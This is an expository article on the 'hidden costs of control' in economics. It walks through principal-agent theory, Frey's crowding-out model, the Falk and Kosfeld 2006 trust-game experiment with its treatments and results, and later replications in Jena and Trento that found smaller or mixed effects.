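# Hidden costs of control: experiments on trust, restriction and reciprocity

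## Why control was expected to pay, and why some doubted it

The hidden cost of control is a loss that may follow when someone who depends on another person's work restricts that person's choices. The restriction rules out the worst conduct, but it may also make the person less willing to do more than the required minimum. If that willingness falls far enough, the restriction does more harm than good. Economists have studied the effect mostly through laboratory games, where people's choices affect how much money they and a stranger take home. The best-known game comes from *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), a working paper that became a journal article in 2006. Most participants gave less when the other player restricted them.

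Employers restrict and check their workers all the time. Chaudhuri (2022), in *Trust in workers key to corporate success*, quotes a New York Times report that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States track the productivity of individual workers, many in real time. Economists had a simple argument for expecting such measures to benefit employers, at least where they cost little. A minority of economists, and some sociologists and organisation scholars, thought the argument was incomplete.

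### The principal-agent problem

Suppose a homeowner pays a cleaner a fixed fee for an afternoon's work and goes out. Economists call the homeowner the principal, the party who depends on another's work and sets its terms. The cleaner is the agent, who does the work. Their interests conflict over effort, because scrubbing the oven tires the cleaner and only the homeowner enjoys the clean oven. IZA World of Labor's *Fairness and motivation* describes the same conflict in employment, where workers prefer a high wage and low effort and employers prefer the reverse.

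The homeowner cannot fully observe the cleaner's effort or write it into the contract. If he could, their conflict would do little damage, because he could pay for the effort he wanted. A tidy kitchen at six o'clock may mean that the cleaner worked hard, or that nobody had cooked since her last visit. Nor can a contract list every job that might turn out to matter, and a court could hardly establish afterwards whether she had dusted carefully. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. The agent decides what to do about anything the contract leaves out, and the principal-agent problem is how to get good work from her anyway.

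Suppose the homeowner can now set a minimum number of jobs. The afternoon offers twenty small jobs, each of some value to him, and the fee stays the same however many the cleaner finishes. Let *x* be the number of jobs, *w* the fee and *c(x)* the cleaner's cost of effort, which rises with every job. Without a minimum, a purely self-interested cleaner maximises *w* − *c(x)* by choosing *x* = 0. If the homeowner requires at least five jobs, her best choice becomes *x* = 5, and he gains five jobs without raising the fee. Falk and Kosfeld reasoned in the same way that, in their own game, restriction is optimal for the principal whenever he expects the agent to behave opportunistically.

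Economists know that few cleaners are that selfish. Theories of social preferences assume that people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. Someone may dislike earning much more than the person she deals with (a taste for fairness), or may be willing to give up a little so that someone else gains a lot (a taste for efficiency). A cleaner with either taste might do twelve jobs without being required to. Does the homeowner then have a reason not to set a requirement?

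The homeowner does not lose by setting a minimum, as long as the agent cares only about outcomes. Suppose she ranks the possible values of *x* by what each brings to the two of them, and call her favourite *x\**. If *x\** is twelve, a minimum of five leaves it available. Twelve jobs still take her the same effort and bring the homeowner the same benefit, and the minimum adds no new options, so she still does twelve. If *x\** is three, she can no longer choose it and must do at least five. The restriction therefore raises the contributions of some agents and leaves the rest unchanged. An agent who ranks choices by their outcomes could give less because of it only if she were indifferent between two amounts.

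An agent who does twelve jobs when free but only seven when required to do at least five must therefore care about something besides who ends up with what, such as the opinion of her that the requirement conveys or the loss of the choice itself.

### Frey's two effects

The first doubts about outside incentives concerned payment rather than restriction. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would reduce people's willingness to donate it. Frey and Jegen (2000) point out in *Motivation Crowding Theory* that he had little evidence. Two leading economists, Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, reviewed the book and could see no reason why a higher price should bring in less blood. Meanwhile, psychologists led by Edward Deci found in laboratory experiments that money could weaken intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something for no apparent reward except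 the activity itself. Economists later called this effect "crowding out".

The economist Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, applied the idea to supervision. He argued that closer monitoring has a disciplining effect, because an agent who expects a check works harder. It also has a crowding-out effect wherever principal and agent have a "psychological contract", an unwritten understanding of mutual good faith, because the agent takes the closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and reduces her effort. Frey expected crowding out to dominate in personal relationships and the disciplining effect in abstract ones, such as a competitive market. For example, a cleaner who has come every week for ten years would have more reason to resent a new camera in the hall than an agency cleaner who has never met the homeowner.

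Frey and Jegen put the two effects into a small model. An agent chooses performance *P* to maximise benefit minus cost, *B(P,E)* − *C(P,E)*, where *E* is the strength of the principal's outside intervention, whether a reward, a command or a check. At the best *P* the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Differentiating that condition shows how performance responds when the principal intervenes more strongly:

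dP\*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is positive if, as is usually assumed, the marginal cost of performing rises with performance and the marginal benefit falls. The sign of the overall effect then depends on the numerator. C_PE is the intervention's effect on the marginal cost of performing. A penalty for shirking in effect lowers that cost, so C_PE is negative, which raises performance. This is the disciplining effect. B_PE is the intervention's effect on the agent's marginal benefit from performing, which includes her satisfaction in doing the job well. Standard theory implicitly assumes that B_PE is zero. If the intervention reduces her satisfaction, B_PE is negative too, and performance falls whenever this loss is larger than the disciplining effect.

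The algebra does not fix the sizes of the two terms, but it allows effort to fall and then rise as the intervention gets stronger. Frey and Jegen draw this as a supply curve that shifts backwards and then resumes its upward slope. Once the intervention has destroyed the agent's own motivation, there is none left to lose, so stronger incentives raise effort again. A mild intervention could therefore be worse than either no intervention or a strong one.

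Frey and Jegen name two psychological processes by which an intervention may spoil people's satisfaction. In the first, impaired self-determination, people feel that someone else now determines what they do, and they may stop finding their own reasons to do it. In the second, impaired self-esteem, people whose goodwill goes unacknowledged may feel that the other party has rejected it. Both processes depend on how the agent perceives the intervention. If she experiences it as supportive, it may strengthen her motivation, which Frey and Jegen call crowding in.

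In 2000 the evidence on supervision was thin. Frey and Jegen rely mainly on a 1995 study by Barkema of 116 managers in medium-sized Dutch firms. It measured effort by hours worked, and supervision by how regular and formal the managers' evaluations were and how explicit their criteria were. Stricter supervision by a parent company went with longer hours, stricter supervision by the board of directors had no significant relation to hours, and stricter supervision by the firm's own chief executive went with shorter hours. Frey's argument predicts this order, since supervision becomes more personal from parent company to board to chief executive. But hours are a poor measure of effort, and Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, object that nothing tied the content of the evaluations to the work the managers did. Causation could also run the other way, since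 a chief executive may well supervise managers more strictly if they work shorter hours.

Most economists of the time accepted that crowding out was possible but doubted that it mattered. Frey and Jegen quote Canice Prendergast's 1999 survey of incentives in firms, which found little conclusive evidence for it, particularly in workplaces. Psychologists also disagreed about the effect. One pair of reviewers pooled the existing experiments and called it largely a myth. Deci and two colleagues responded with a larger review of 97 experimental effects and found that tangible rewards reliably undermined motivation for interesting tasks. They argued that the earlier reviewers had mixed in dull tasks, for which participants had no motivation to lose. Frey and Jegen side with Deci, and the point about dull tasks is a good one. However, those experiments tested the effects of rewards, which are quite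 different from a minimum set by a boss.

### Distrust that confirms itself

Frey's argument is about how an agent responds to supervision. The sociologist Luhmann had been concerned with trust since the late 1960s. In *Trust and Power*, he treated it as a basic fact of social life, without which, he wrote, a person could not even get up in the morning. He also described distrust as something that tends to confirm itself. For example, the homeowner might suspect that the cleaner will shirk and set a minimum. She resents it and does only the minimum. He comes home, counts five finished jobs and concludes that he was right to insist. Since he never sees what she would have done if left free, he has no reason to change his mind.

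Organisation scholars in the 1990s turned a similar argument against economic theory itself. Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, defended describing economic agents as opportunistic, meaning "self-interest seeking with guile", and acknowledged that this description had become controversial. His critics charged that it was dangerous as well as wrong, because a firm that assumes its managers are opportunists will design its controls accordingly, and people under such controls lose their reasons for behaving any better. Other scholars directed a milder version of this criticism at agency theory, the branch of economics that deals with principals and agents. They argued that some managers are stewards, who already share their organisation's aims, and that a theory built on conflicting interests gives bad advice about them. The charge that controls worsen conduct is very hard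 to test inside a firm. A company with unreliable managers has good reason to control them, so an observer who finds strict controls and poor conduct together cannot tell which came first.

### What a laboratory game can test

An experimenter can recreate a simplified version of the cleaner's situation. One participant, the agent, holds some money and may pass part of it to another, the principal, who gains more than the agent gives up. The amount passed represents effort. Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to impose a minimum amount.

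The details of such a game rule out rival explanations. The participants play for real money, so generosity costs the agent something. They stay anonymous, so she cannot be acting to avoid reproach or earn a good reputation. They interact only once, because in a longer relationship even a selfish agent might work well to keep the principal's favour. The experimenter assigns the roles at random, so principals and agents do not differ systematically as people.

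Many of these experiments also use the strategy method. Before the agent learns the principal's decision, she states what she will pass on if he leaves her free and what she will pass on if he imposes the minimum. The answer that matches his actual decision determines the payments. The difference between her two answers measures her control aversion, her tendency to give less under control than when free. Without this method, the experimenter could only compare agents whose principals chose control with agents whose principals did not, and would learn little about control if few principals chose it. The method is somewhat artificial, however. An agent who considers the two cases side by side may feel prompted to treat them differently, or may answer more calmly than she would if she had just been restricted.

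Anonymity also has a drawback for testing Frey's theory. He expected the disciplining effect of control to prevail in abstract relationships, and a single encounter between strangers at computer terminals is about as abstract as a relationship can be. A hidden cost in such a game would therefore go further than his theory did, but its absence would not refute him.

Dickinson and Villeval tried to bring the personal relationship into the laboratory. Some of their agents faced changing, anonymous principals. Others kept the same principal, introduced themselves beforehand and knew that agent and principal could comment on each other's decisions at the end. The agents also did a real task instead of picking an effort level from a table, because a task can interest people in the work itself. They moved along a curve on which slow steps were free and fast steps cost money, and the height they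 reached counted as output.

In Dickinson and Villeval's game, the principal set the probability of an audit, from zero to certainty. This is a form of monitoring, which is different from control in the sense used here. Control removes choices, so if the minimum is five jobs, the cleaner cannot do four. Monitoring means checking what the agent does, with or without a penalty, and it may leave every choice open. An agent who was not audited earned 100 points whatever her output. An audit cut her pay to 60 if she had produced at least 40 units but fewer than the desired 75, and to 20 if she had produced fewer than 40. Reaching 40 cost her nothing, and reaching 75 cost 20 points on average. Stopping at 40 therefore saved her 20 points on average but risked losing 40, so a selfish agent should go on to 75 once the probability of an audit reached one half.

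Most agents worked harder when monitored, in both personal and anonymous pairs. A significant proportion reached the desired output even when their principal had shown no willingness to monitor, which self-interest cannot explain. Crowding out appeared only when the pair had a personal link, the principal profited from the agent's output, and monitoring exceeded the level expected under self-interested play. This partly supports Frey, but he had expected crowding out to outweigh the disciplining effect of monitoring in personal pairs, and it did not. The personal pairs differed from the anonymous ones in acquaintance, repetition and the prospect of a conversation, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

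### Hidden cost and net effect

A hidden cost is also different from a loss. This example uses invented figures for the number of jobs three cleaners each do when they are free to choose and when they must do at least five.

| Cleaner | Free | Minimum of five | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Willing | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Generous | 14 | 9 | −5 |

The four jobs gained from the reluctant cleaner are the disciplining effect, which arises because a minimum requirement lifts choices that would have fallen below it. The seven jobs lost from the other two are the hidden cost of control. A homeowner who employs one cleaner of each type ends up three jobs worse off, which is the net effect. If he employs three reluctant cleaners and one of each other type, the disciplining effect grows to twelve jobs and the hidden cost stays at seven. Control now leaves him five jobs better off,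 although each type of cleaner reacts as before. An experiment may therefore find plenty of control aversion even when principals have no reason to stop controlling.

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the Falk and Kosfeld game with a compulsory transfer of 10 units. They also found that control had hidden costs, but these did not outweigh its benefits, and most principals chose to control.

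## The Falk and Kosfeld experiment

Falk and Kosfeld reduced the cleaner's situation to two decisions. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chooses a number *x* of points to give up, and the principal receives twice that number, so she ends with 120 − *x* and he ends with 2*x*. Each point she gives up raises their combined earnings by one point. If she gives up 40, both end with 80.

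Before the agent chooses *x*, the principal decides whether to leave her free to give any whole number from 0 to 120 or to rule out the lowest amounts by imposing a minimum. The minimum was 10 in the 2004 working paper. Falk and Kosfeld's 2006 article in the *American Economic Review*, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, also covers minimums of 5 and 20. Imposing the minimum costs the principal nothing and guarantees him twice its amount, but he cannot pick its size. The minimum resembles compulsory attendance if *x* stands for hours of work, or a quality standard if *x* stands for the quality of a product.

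The agent has 120 points whether or not the principal restricts her, so leaving her free does not make her richer. In several earlier experiments on trust and incentives, a trusting principal did make the agent richer, and an agent who then behaved well might have been returning a favour. Falk and Kosfeld wanted to exclude that explanation.

In all, 804 students in Zurich took part. They read neutral instructions that did not mention trust or distrust, then played once on computers. The version with a minimum of 10 had 72 principals and 72 agents. A session lasted about 40 minutes, and students earned an average of 24.10 Swiss francs, about 19 dollars at the time.

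### The six treatments

A "treatment" is one version of the game, played by its own group of participants. Falk and Kosfeld named their treatments after the size of the minimum. In the three main treatments, C5, C10 and C20, the agents answered by the strategy method.

The other three treatments are variations on C10. In SR10 the agent chose after learning her principal's decision, as she would in ordinary life. In EX10 the rules required every agent to give at least 10, so the principal had no decision to make. In GE10 the principal set a wage as well as deciding whether to control the agent, which added an element of gift exchange.

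### What three kinds of agent would do

Control always pays against a purely selfish agent, who gives the least she can.

An agent with a taste for equality is more interesting, because she may give a good deal. Falk and Kosfeld took their prediction for her from a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a person loses some satisfaction for every point by which she is ahead of the other player. Write β for the strength of that dislike. As long as the agent is ahead, which means for any *x* below 40, her satisfaction is

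(120 − *x*) − β[(120 − *x*) − 2*x*] = 120 − *x* − β(120 − 3*x*)

Giving one more point costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 3, so her satisfaction changes by 3β − 1. She gives nothing if β is below one third, but if it is above one third she gives until the two are equal at *x* = 40, and stops there because giving more would put her behind. A minimum of 10 raises what the low-β agent gives from 0 to 10, while the high-β agent still gives 40. Non-linear versions of the model allow amounts in between, but a minimum does not reduce what an agent gives in any of them.

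Theories in which people respond to intentions do no better at explaining why a principal should choose not to control an agent. Suppose an agent plans to give 30 whether or not she is controlled. The freedom to give less than 10 is worth nothing to her, so the principal is not being kind by allowing it. That freedom benefits only an agent who plans to give less than 10, and a principal who foresees this has good reason to control her.

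Falk and Kosfeld therefore added a third kind, the control-averse agent, and suggested that she takes control as a sign that the principal expects little of her. If he expected her to give at least 10 anyway, he would have no reason to impose that minimum. Her inference may be unfair to him, since a cautious principal might think well of most agents and still want the guaranteed points, and she cannot tell caution from suspicion.

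### What the agents gave

Falk and Kosfeld found the following average transfers in the three main treatments. The last two columns are simple subtractions.

| Treatment | Controlled | Free | Change under control | Given above the minimum when controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | −12.9 | 7.2 |
| C10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | −5.5 | 7.5 |
| C20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | −1.3 | 5.4 |

The falls are statistically significant in C5 and C10 but not in C20. In C5, a principal could expect about 24 points if he controlled the agent and about 50 if he left the agent free. In C20 the figures were about 51 and 53, so control made almost no difference to him on average.

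Free agents gave about 25 points in all three treatments. This similarity is reassuring, since they had the same options each time and the treatments differed only in the restriction the principal had chosen not to impose. Giving 40 points would have made the two players equal, so the typical free agent was moderately generous but still ended with more than the principal.

Among controlled agents, the average transfer rose by about as much as the minimum did. The minimum was 5 points higher in C10 than in C5, and agents gave 5.3 points more. It was 10 points higher in C20 than in C10, and they gave 7.9 more. So the damage seems to come mainly from the decision to control at all, and a principal who does control is better off with a high minimum than with a low one. The journal article accordingly describes the effect of control on the principal's earnings as "nonmonotonic". Frey and Jegen's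 model had allowed for the same pattern in performance. However, the experimenters set the minimum, so agents had no reason to blame the principal for its size. They might have reacted more strongly to a principal who could have chosen 5 but insisted on 20.

In C10, the median transfer was also lower under control, and a majority of the agents were control-averse, so the averages do not come from just a few people who reacted strongly. Only a minority behaved as standard theory predicts and always gave the least they could. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) made their data public in *Replication data for: The Hidden Costs of Control* so that others could check such results.

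The control-averse agents earned more by reacting as they did. In C5 the average agent kept about 95 points when free and about 108 when controlled. If she was punishing the principal, she did it by giving him less, which left her about 13 points richer. Experimenters usually treat an act as stronger evidence of a motive when it costs the person money than when it earns them money. Here, an agent who resented being controlled and an agent who was glad of an excuse to keep her money would have acted the same way. The two players together earned less, because each point the agent withheld would have been worth two to the principal.

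### Separating the gain from the loss

The averages in the table mix two opposite effects, which simple arithmetic can pull apart. For a single agent, let *x*_NC be what she gives when free, *x*_C what she gives when controlled, and *m* the minimum. Control changes the principal's earnings by 2(*x*_C − *x*_NC), and this total is the sum of a direct and an indirect part:

direct effect = 2 max(*m* − *x*_NC, 0)

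indirect effect = 2(*x*_C − max(*m*, *x*_NC))

The direct effect is the disciplining effect. The indirect effect is any further change, and when it is negative, its size is the hidden cost of control. The two always add up to the total effect, because the *m* terms cancel if the agent would have given less than *m*, and the direct effect is zero if she would have given more.

Two invented agents facing a minimum of 10 illustrate the direct and indirect effects. The selfish agent gives 0 when free and 10 when controlled, so the direct effect is 2(10 − 0) = 20 points and the indirect effect is 2(10 − 10) = 0. The control-averse agent gives 30 when free and 12 when controlled. Because she gives more than the minimum when free, the direct effect is zero, and the indirect effect is 2(12 − 30) = −36 points. A principal equally likely to face either agent loses 8 points on average by controlling.

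The hidden cost comes entirely from agents who would have given more than the minimum without being controlled, and whom the principal therefore had no need to control. Agents who would have given less cannot add to the hidden cost, because under control they must still give at least the minimum.

The same arithmetic gives bounds on the hidden cost in the actual experiment. In C5 the minimum can raise an agent's transfer by at most 5 points, so the average disciplining effect was between 0 and 5 points. Transfers still fell by 12.9 points, so the hidden cost was between 12.9 and 17.9 points per agent. In C10 every control-averse agent must have given more than 10 when free, or she could not have given less when controlled. These agents were a majority, so fewer than half of all agents could have given less than 10 when free, and the average disciplining effect was less than 5 points. The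 hidden cost in C10 was therefore between 5.5 and 10.5 points per agent, roughly a quarter to a half of what free agents gave.

No such precision is possible for C20, where a minimum of 20 could have raised transfers a great deal. But the small net effect certainly does not mean that agents had stopped minding control. Unless nearly everyone gave close to the average when free, some agents must have been giving less than 20. Other agents reduced their transfers under control by slightly more in total than the minimum added from these low givers.

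### When control breaks even

Suppose a share *s*⁺ of agents give more when controlled, by an average of *g* points, and a share *s*⁻ give less, by an average of *l* points. The rest do not react and drop out of the sum. The average transfer then changes by *s*⁺*g* − *s*⁻*l*, and control pays when

*s*⁺*g* > *s*⁻*l*

For control to raise the average transfer, the share of agents who transfer more under control, times their average increase, must exceed the share who transfer less, times their average decrease. The second product was larger by 12.9 points in C5, 5.5 in C10 and only 1.3 in C20.

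The condition shows that this sequence can occur without any change in people's attitudes, such as agents resenting a high minimum less than a low one. For example, a population might contain only two types, a selfish agent who always gives the least she can and a control-averse agent who gives 30 when free and the minimum when controlled.

| Minimum | Gain from a selfish agent | Loss from a control-averse agent | Selfish agents needed for each control-averse one to break even |
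|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | ½ |

Each type follows the same rule in every row. With a minimum of 5, control benefits the principal only if selfish agents outnumber control-averse ones by more than five to one. With a minimum of 20, it does so even if there are nearly twice as many control-averse agents as selfish ones. A higher minimum gets more from selfish agents and limits how much control-averse agents can reduce what they give. At a minimum of 30, nobody in this population could give less than she would have given freely, so control could only benefit the principal.

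The real agents were less extreme, since even when controlled they gave on average between 5 and 8 points more than the minimum. But here too, whether control benefits the principal depends on how high the minimum is as well as on the mix of agents.

Economists have long puzzled over why contracts leave out obligations that a court could easily verify. One explanation is that the parties can renegotiate later, so the detail is not worth writing down. Another is that asking for a very complete contract gives the other side reason to be suspicious of the person asking. Falk and Kosfeld add that a principal may leave terms out because including them would offend an agent who intended to do more. Their results support this where the enforceable minimum is low compared with what people give voluntarily, as in C5. In C20, a principal would have lost almost nothing by writing the minimum into the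 contract.

### Was it the principal's decision that mattered?

A minimum might reduce transfers for reasons unrelated to distrust. Agents might take the number 10 on the screen as a sign that something near 10 is a normal amount to give, or they might find a shorter list of options less inviting. The EX10 treatment tested for this. Its agents had the same options and payoffs as controlled agents in C10, but the minimum was set by the rules instead of the principal.

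Agents in EX10 gave an average of 28.7 points, compared with 17.5 from controlled agents in C10. Neither selfishness nor a preference for equality predicts a difference between the two. The gap is strong evidence against the idea that a minimum of 10 lowers transfers by itself, and it suggests that people respond to the principal's choice to impose it.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because C10 agents considered both cases side by side, while EX10 agents had only one to think about. This may account for some of the 11.2-point gap. Oddly, the restricted agents in EX10 also gave more than the free agents in C10, who averaged 23.0. None of the three kinds of agent would do that. Chance may account for it, since EX10 had only 36 agents and the two treatments used different people.

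In SR10, each agent faced only the decision her own principal had made, which addresses the concern about paired answers. Controlled agents again gave less than free ones, so the hidden cost does not depend on asking people to imagine both cases at once.

Falk and Kosfeld also asked agents how they had perceived the decision to control. Most of those who had reacted negatively said it signaled distrust and limited their freedom to choose. Both descriptions are consistent with their behavior, and EX10 suggests that the limit offended them chiefly because a person had set it. But people who have just given a stranger less money have a reason to find fault with him, and because the agents answered afterward, we can't tell whether the feeling or the decision came first. The answers also don't separate distrust from lost freedom, since every controlled agent in C10 had experienced both. Later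 researchers have based rival theories on that distinction.

In a further questionnaire, people said how motivated they would be to work in hypothetical workplaces, with and without control by the employer. They reported less motivation where the employer exercised control. This makes it less likely that control aversion occurs only in games played for points. However, nobody's income depended on the answers, and people who say they would resent a supervisor would not necessarily work badly for him.

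### Did distrust fulfil its own prophecy?

Most principals in the 2004 experiment left the agent free. Those who controlled their agents expected less of them than those who trusted, and Falk and Kosfeld report that agents' behaviour roughly confirmed both groups' expectations. They took this as support for Luhmann's writing on distrust, and called it a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

Falk and Kosfeld illustrate the idea with a story from the memoirs of David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard. In the late 1930s Packard worked for General Electric, which closely guarded its tools and parts to prevent theft. Many employees responded to this open suspicion by taking whatever they could. At his own company Packard had the storerooms left open, partly so that engineers could take parts home and try out ideas at the weekend. As the company's successful founder, Packard is not a neutral source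 on the merits of his own policy.

The results of C5 show that the story oversimplifies the prophecy. Principals who controlled in that treatment stated how much they would have expected from the agent if they had trusted her. Their average answer was 12.8 points, but free agents gave 25.1, about twice as much. The principals were wrong about what a trusted agent would do, and controlling her did not make their belief true.

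Yet it would have looked true to those principals. Principals who controlled received an average transfer of 12.2, close to the 12.8 they had expected from an uncontrolled agent. They never saw what they would have received without controlling the agent.

So distrust in C5 prevented its own correction, which is a weaker effect than fulfilling itself. Luhmann's description is compatible with this weaker effect. The stronger effect, in which suspicion makes trustworthy people untrustworthy, would require agents to keep behaving badly after the control has been lifted, and no agent in this experiment had the chance to do so.

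Control was not a good choice even by the pessimists' own estimate. If a free agent had given only 12.8, a principal would have earned 25.6 points by trusting her and 24.4 by controlling her. A principal could expect to gain from control only if he thought agents would still give well above the minimum after he imposed it. He might also have controlled out of caution, but in C5 this guaranteed him just 10 points. Caution is a much better reason for control in C20, where control guaranteed a principal 40 points and lowered his average earnings by less than 3.

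### What a single round leaves out

Because each pair met only once, no principal could learn from what happened. In a firm, a manager who controls one team and leaves another alone may notice the difference, or may relax a rule for a month to see the effect. Such experience might soon correct the mistaken belief in C5, though the belief might last for years if the manager never tries relaxing control.

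Agents could not adjust either. A worker who feels insulted by a minimum on her first morning may have stopped noticing it by the end of the year, and the experiment would then overstate the hidden cost. Or her resentment could grow, and she could express it in other ways or leave for an employer who does not control her. In the game, she had no other employer to go to and no earlier treatment to compare with the present one. A lasting relationship would also make trust less risky for the principal, since he could impose the minimum next time on an agent who gave too little.

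Timing also matters. These agents knew that their principal could choose whether to restrict them in particular, although he knew nothing about them. An employer more often sets a minimum for everyone before a particular worker arrives, and that worker may take it no more personally than the EX10 agents took theirs.

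## Repetitions of the experiment and the conditions that matter

Falk and Kosfeld's participants were all students in Zurich, so their result might be particular to that group. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, also had theoretical reasons to doubt it. Research on leadership led them to expect, as Frey had, that control would do little harm between anonymous strangers. The agent in this game also decides almost alone how much both players earn, so she could easily forgive a principal who took a small precaution.

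Ploner and colleagues therefore repeated C5 and C10 with the original software, instructions and questionnaires, which Kosfeld gave them. They left out C20, where the original experiment had found no significant net effect.

### Three repetitions in Jena and Trento

The first repetition used 118 students in Jena, in eastern Germany, from a fairly even mix of fields of study. The second used 116 students in Trento, in northern Italy, where nearly 60 percent studied business or economics. Because these two groups differed in both field of study and location, the third repetition used 130 students in Jena with roughly the same mix of fields as the Trento group. As in Zurich, each student played once, and agents answered by the strategy method.

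The last two rows of the table come from a later version in which students played for a flat fee.

| Group | Minimum | Controlled | Free | Agents who gave less under control | Principals who controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich (original) | 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 64% | 26% |
| Zurich (original) | 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 57% | 29% |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 5 | 13.8 | 16.7 | 40% | 50% |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 10 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 28% | 83% |
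| Trento | 5 | 12.1 | 11.2 | 29% | 64% |
| Trento | 10 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 23% | 77% |
| Jena, mostly economics | 5 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 41% | 53% |
| Jena, mostly economics | 10 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 45% | 64% |
| Jena, flat fee | 5 | 16.8 | 21.4 | 44% | 42% |
| Jena, flat fee | 10 | 20.6 | 27.8 | 46% | 44% |

Among the students who played for money in Jena and Trento, control significantly reduced the average transfer only in the third repetition, with a minimum of 5. In Trento, a minimum of 10 significantly increased it. The other four differences could easily be due to chance.

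To test for the hidden cost separately, Ploner and colleagues followed Falk and Kosfeld in first raising every transfer made without control that was below the minimum to the minimum, which removes the disciplining effect. They found significant hidden costs in both Jena repetitions but not in Trento. However, one Trento agent gave nothing when free and 40 when controlled, probably because of a typing error. Without that answer, the hidden cost in Trento's C5 is significant too.

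One answer could matter so much because each treatment had only about 30 agents, compared with at least 70 in Zurich. Another repetition, by Petra Hagemann in 2007, was also small, and it counts as a failed replication although it found almost the same average effect as Zurich. Kessler and Leider (2014) point out in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* that her 30 agents per treatment gave 5.3 points less under control. The fall in Zurich's C10 was 5.5 points, but only the Zurich result was statistically significant.

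The effects of control were smaller in Jena and Trento than in Zurich, so small groups do not explain the results there. In the pooled data from the three repetitions, control lowered the average transfer by about 2.4 points in C5 and raised it by about half a point in C10. In Zurich it lowered transfers by 12.9 and 5.5 points. About a third of the agents in the repetitions gave less when controlled, compared with about 60 percent in Zurich.

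### Why control did less damage

Ploner and colleagues report enough detail to calculate both sides of the break-even condition. The figures below are in points per agent, averaged over everyone in the treatment.

| Group | Minimum | Gain from agents who gave more | Loss from agents who gave less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich (original) | 5 | 1.1 | 14.0 |
| Zurich (original) | 10 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 5 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
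| Jena, mixed subjects | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Trento | 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Trento | 10 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Jena, mostly economics | 5 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Jena, mostly economics | 10 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

The loss was smaller in every repetition than in Zurich, and the gain was usually larger. Both differences come from how much agents gave when nobody restricted them. Free agents in the first two repetitions gave significantly less than free agents in Zurich, while controlled agents gave similar amounts in all three places. The repetitions therefore had more low transfers for a minimum to raise and fewer high ones for it to reduce.

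In the first Jena repetition with a minimum of 10, for example, control raised the transfers of 59 percent of agents, who had given only about 1 point on average when free. The agents who disliked control reacted as strongly as those in Zurich, giving 16.5 points less on average compared with 13.6, but their share of all agents was only half as large.

Most principals chose well given how these agents behaved. In that treatment, where control clearly raised principals' earnings, 83 percent imposed the minimum. As in Zurich, principals who controlled usually expected less of their agents than those who did not. But Ploner and colleagues note that in both experiments principals stated their expectations after deciding. A principal who had just restricted a stranger might have lowered his estimate to justify himself, which weakens the link between low expectations and control as evidence for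 Luhmann's view of distrust.

Ploner and colleagues conclude that the Zurich students gave so much more when free, and then withdrew so much of it when controlled, because of the characteristics of those particular students. This is largely an argument by elimination, since they could not find out what the Zurich participants had studied or how many were women. They found no responsible characteristic in their own data either. Economics students were never significantly more control-averse than others, and women were significantly more control-averse than men in only one of six comparisons. The Jena students in the third repetition were more control-averse than the Trento students, but this difference was significant only among those studying economics.

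Zurich students don't reward trust in every experiment either. Ploner and colleagues cite one by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, also with students there, in which trusting workers was the best strategy only if employers could base their offers on workers' reputations.

### How the verdict changed

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer subtitled the first report from Jena, a 2007 note on the medium minimum, "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". The 2010 working paper, with three repetitions and 364 students, reported results that "largely conflict with those of the original study". In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) added a fourth repetition, which brought the total to 476 students, and stated that they "largely confirm the existence of hidden costs of control".

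Between 2007 and 2012, the evidence changed less than the wording did. The 2007 note already reported hidden costs. By 2012 they were significant in three of the four repetitions, but they significantly outweighed the benefits of control in only one of the eight treatments. Falk and Kosfeld's claim that some agents give less when controlled held up well, but their claim that principals lose by controlling when the minimum is low or moderate usually failed. Someone interested in how people react to control could fairly call this a successful replication, while an employer deciding whether to set a minimum would call it a failure.

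The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of replications on the website of the open-science group FORRT, records the outcome as "mixed". It lists the 2012 article as the only replication and omits Hagemann's work and a repetition by Schnedler and Vadovic (2007) in *Legitimacy of Control*. Ploner and colleagues compared Schnedler and Vadovic's version of C10 with their own and found almost exactly the same level of control aversion as in the first Jena repetition, well below the level in Zurich.

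### Questionnaires and imaginary money

Falk and Kosfeld had supported their game with a questionnaire about five hypothetical work situations, each with a trusting and a controlling version. The students in Jena and Trento answered it too, right after playing. Every student read one version of each situation and rated on a five-level scale how motivated he or she would be. In all five situations, students who read the controlling version reported less motivation, as in the original study. In Trento this was true in four of the five situations, even though control had raised the average transfer in the game there.

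People therefore gave much the same answers where control had hurt principals as where it had helped them, so the questionnaires did not predict the effect of control on principals' earnings. Falk and Kosfeld had taken the agreement between their game and their questionnaire as a sign that the laboratory results carried over to everyday workplaces. The later data, in which the two disagree, weaken that argument.

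One possible reason is that nobody loses anything by giving a generous or indignant answer. To test this, Ploner and colleagues had 228 more Jena students play the original game for a flat fee of 10 euros, whatever they or their partners chose. Control now significantly reduced the average transfer, by 4.6 points in C5 and 7.2 in C10. Slightly more than half the principals chose not to control their agents.

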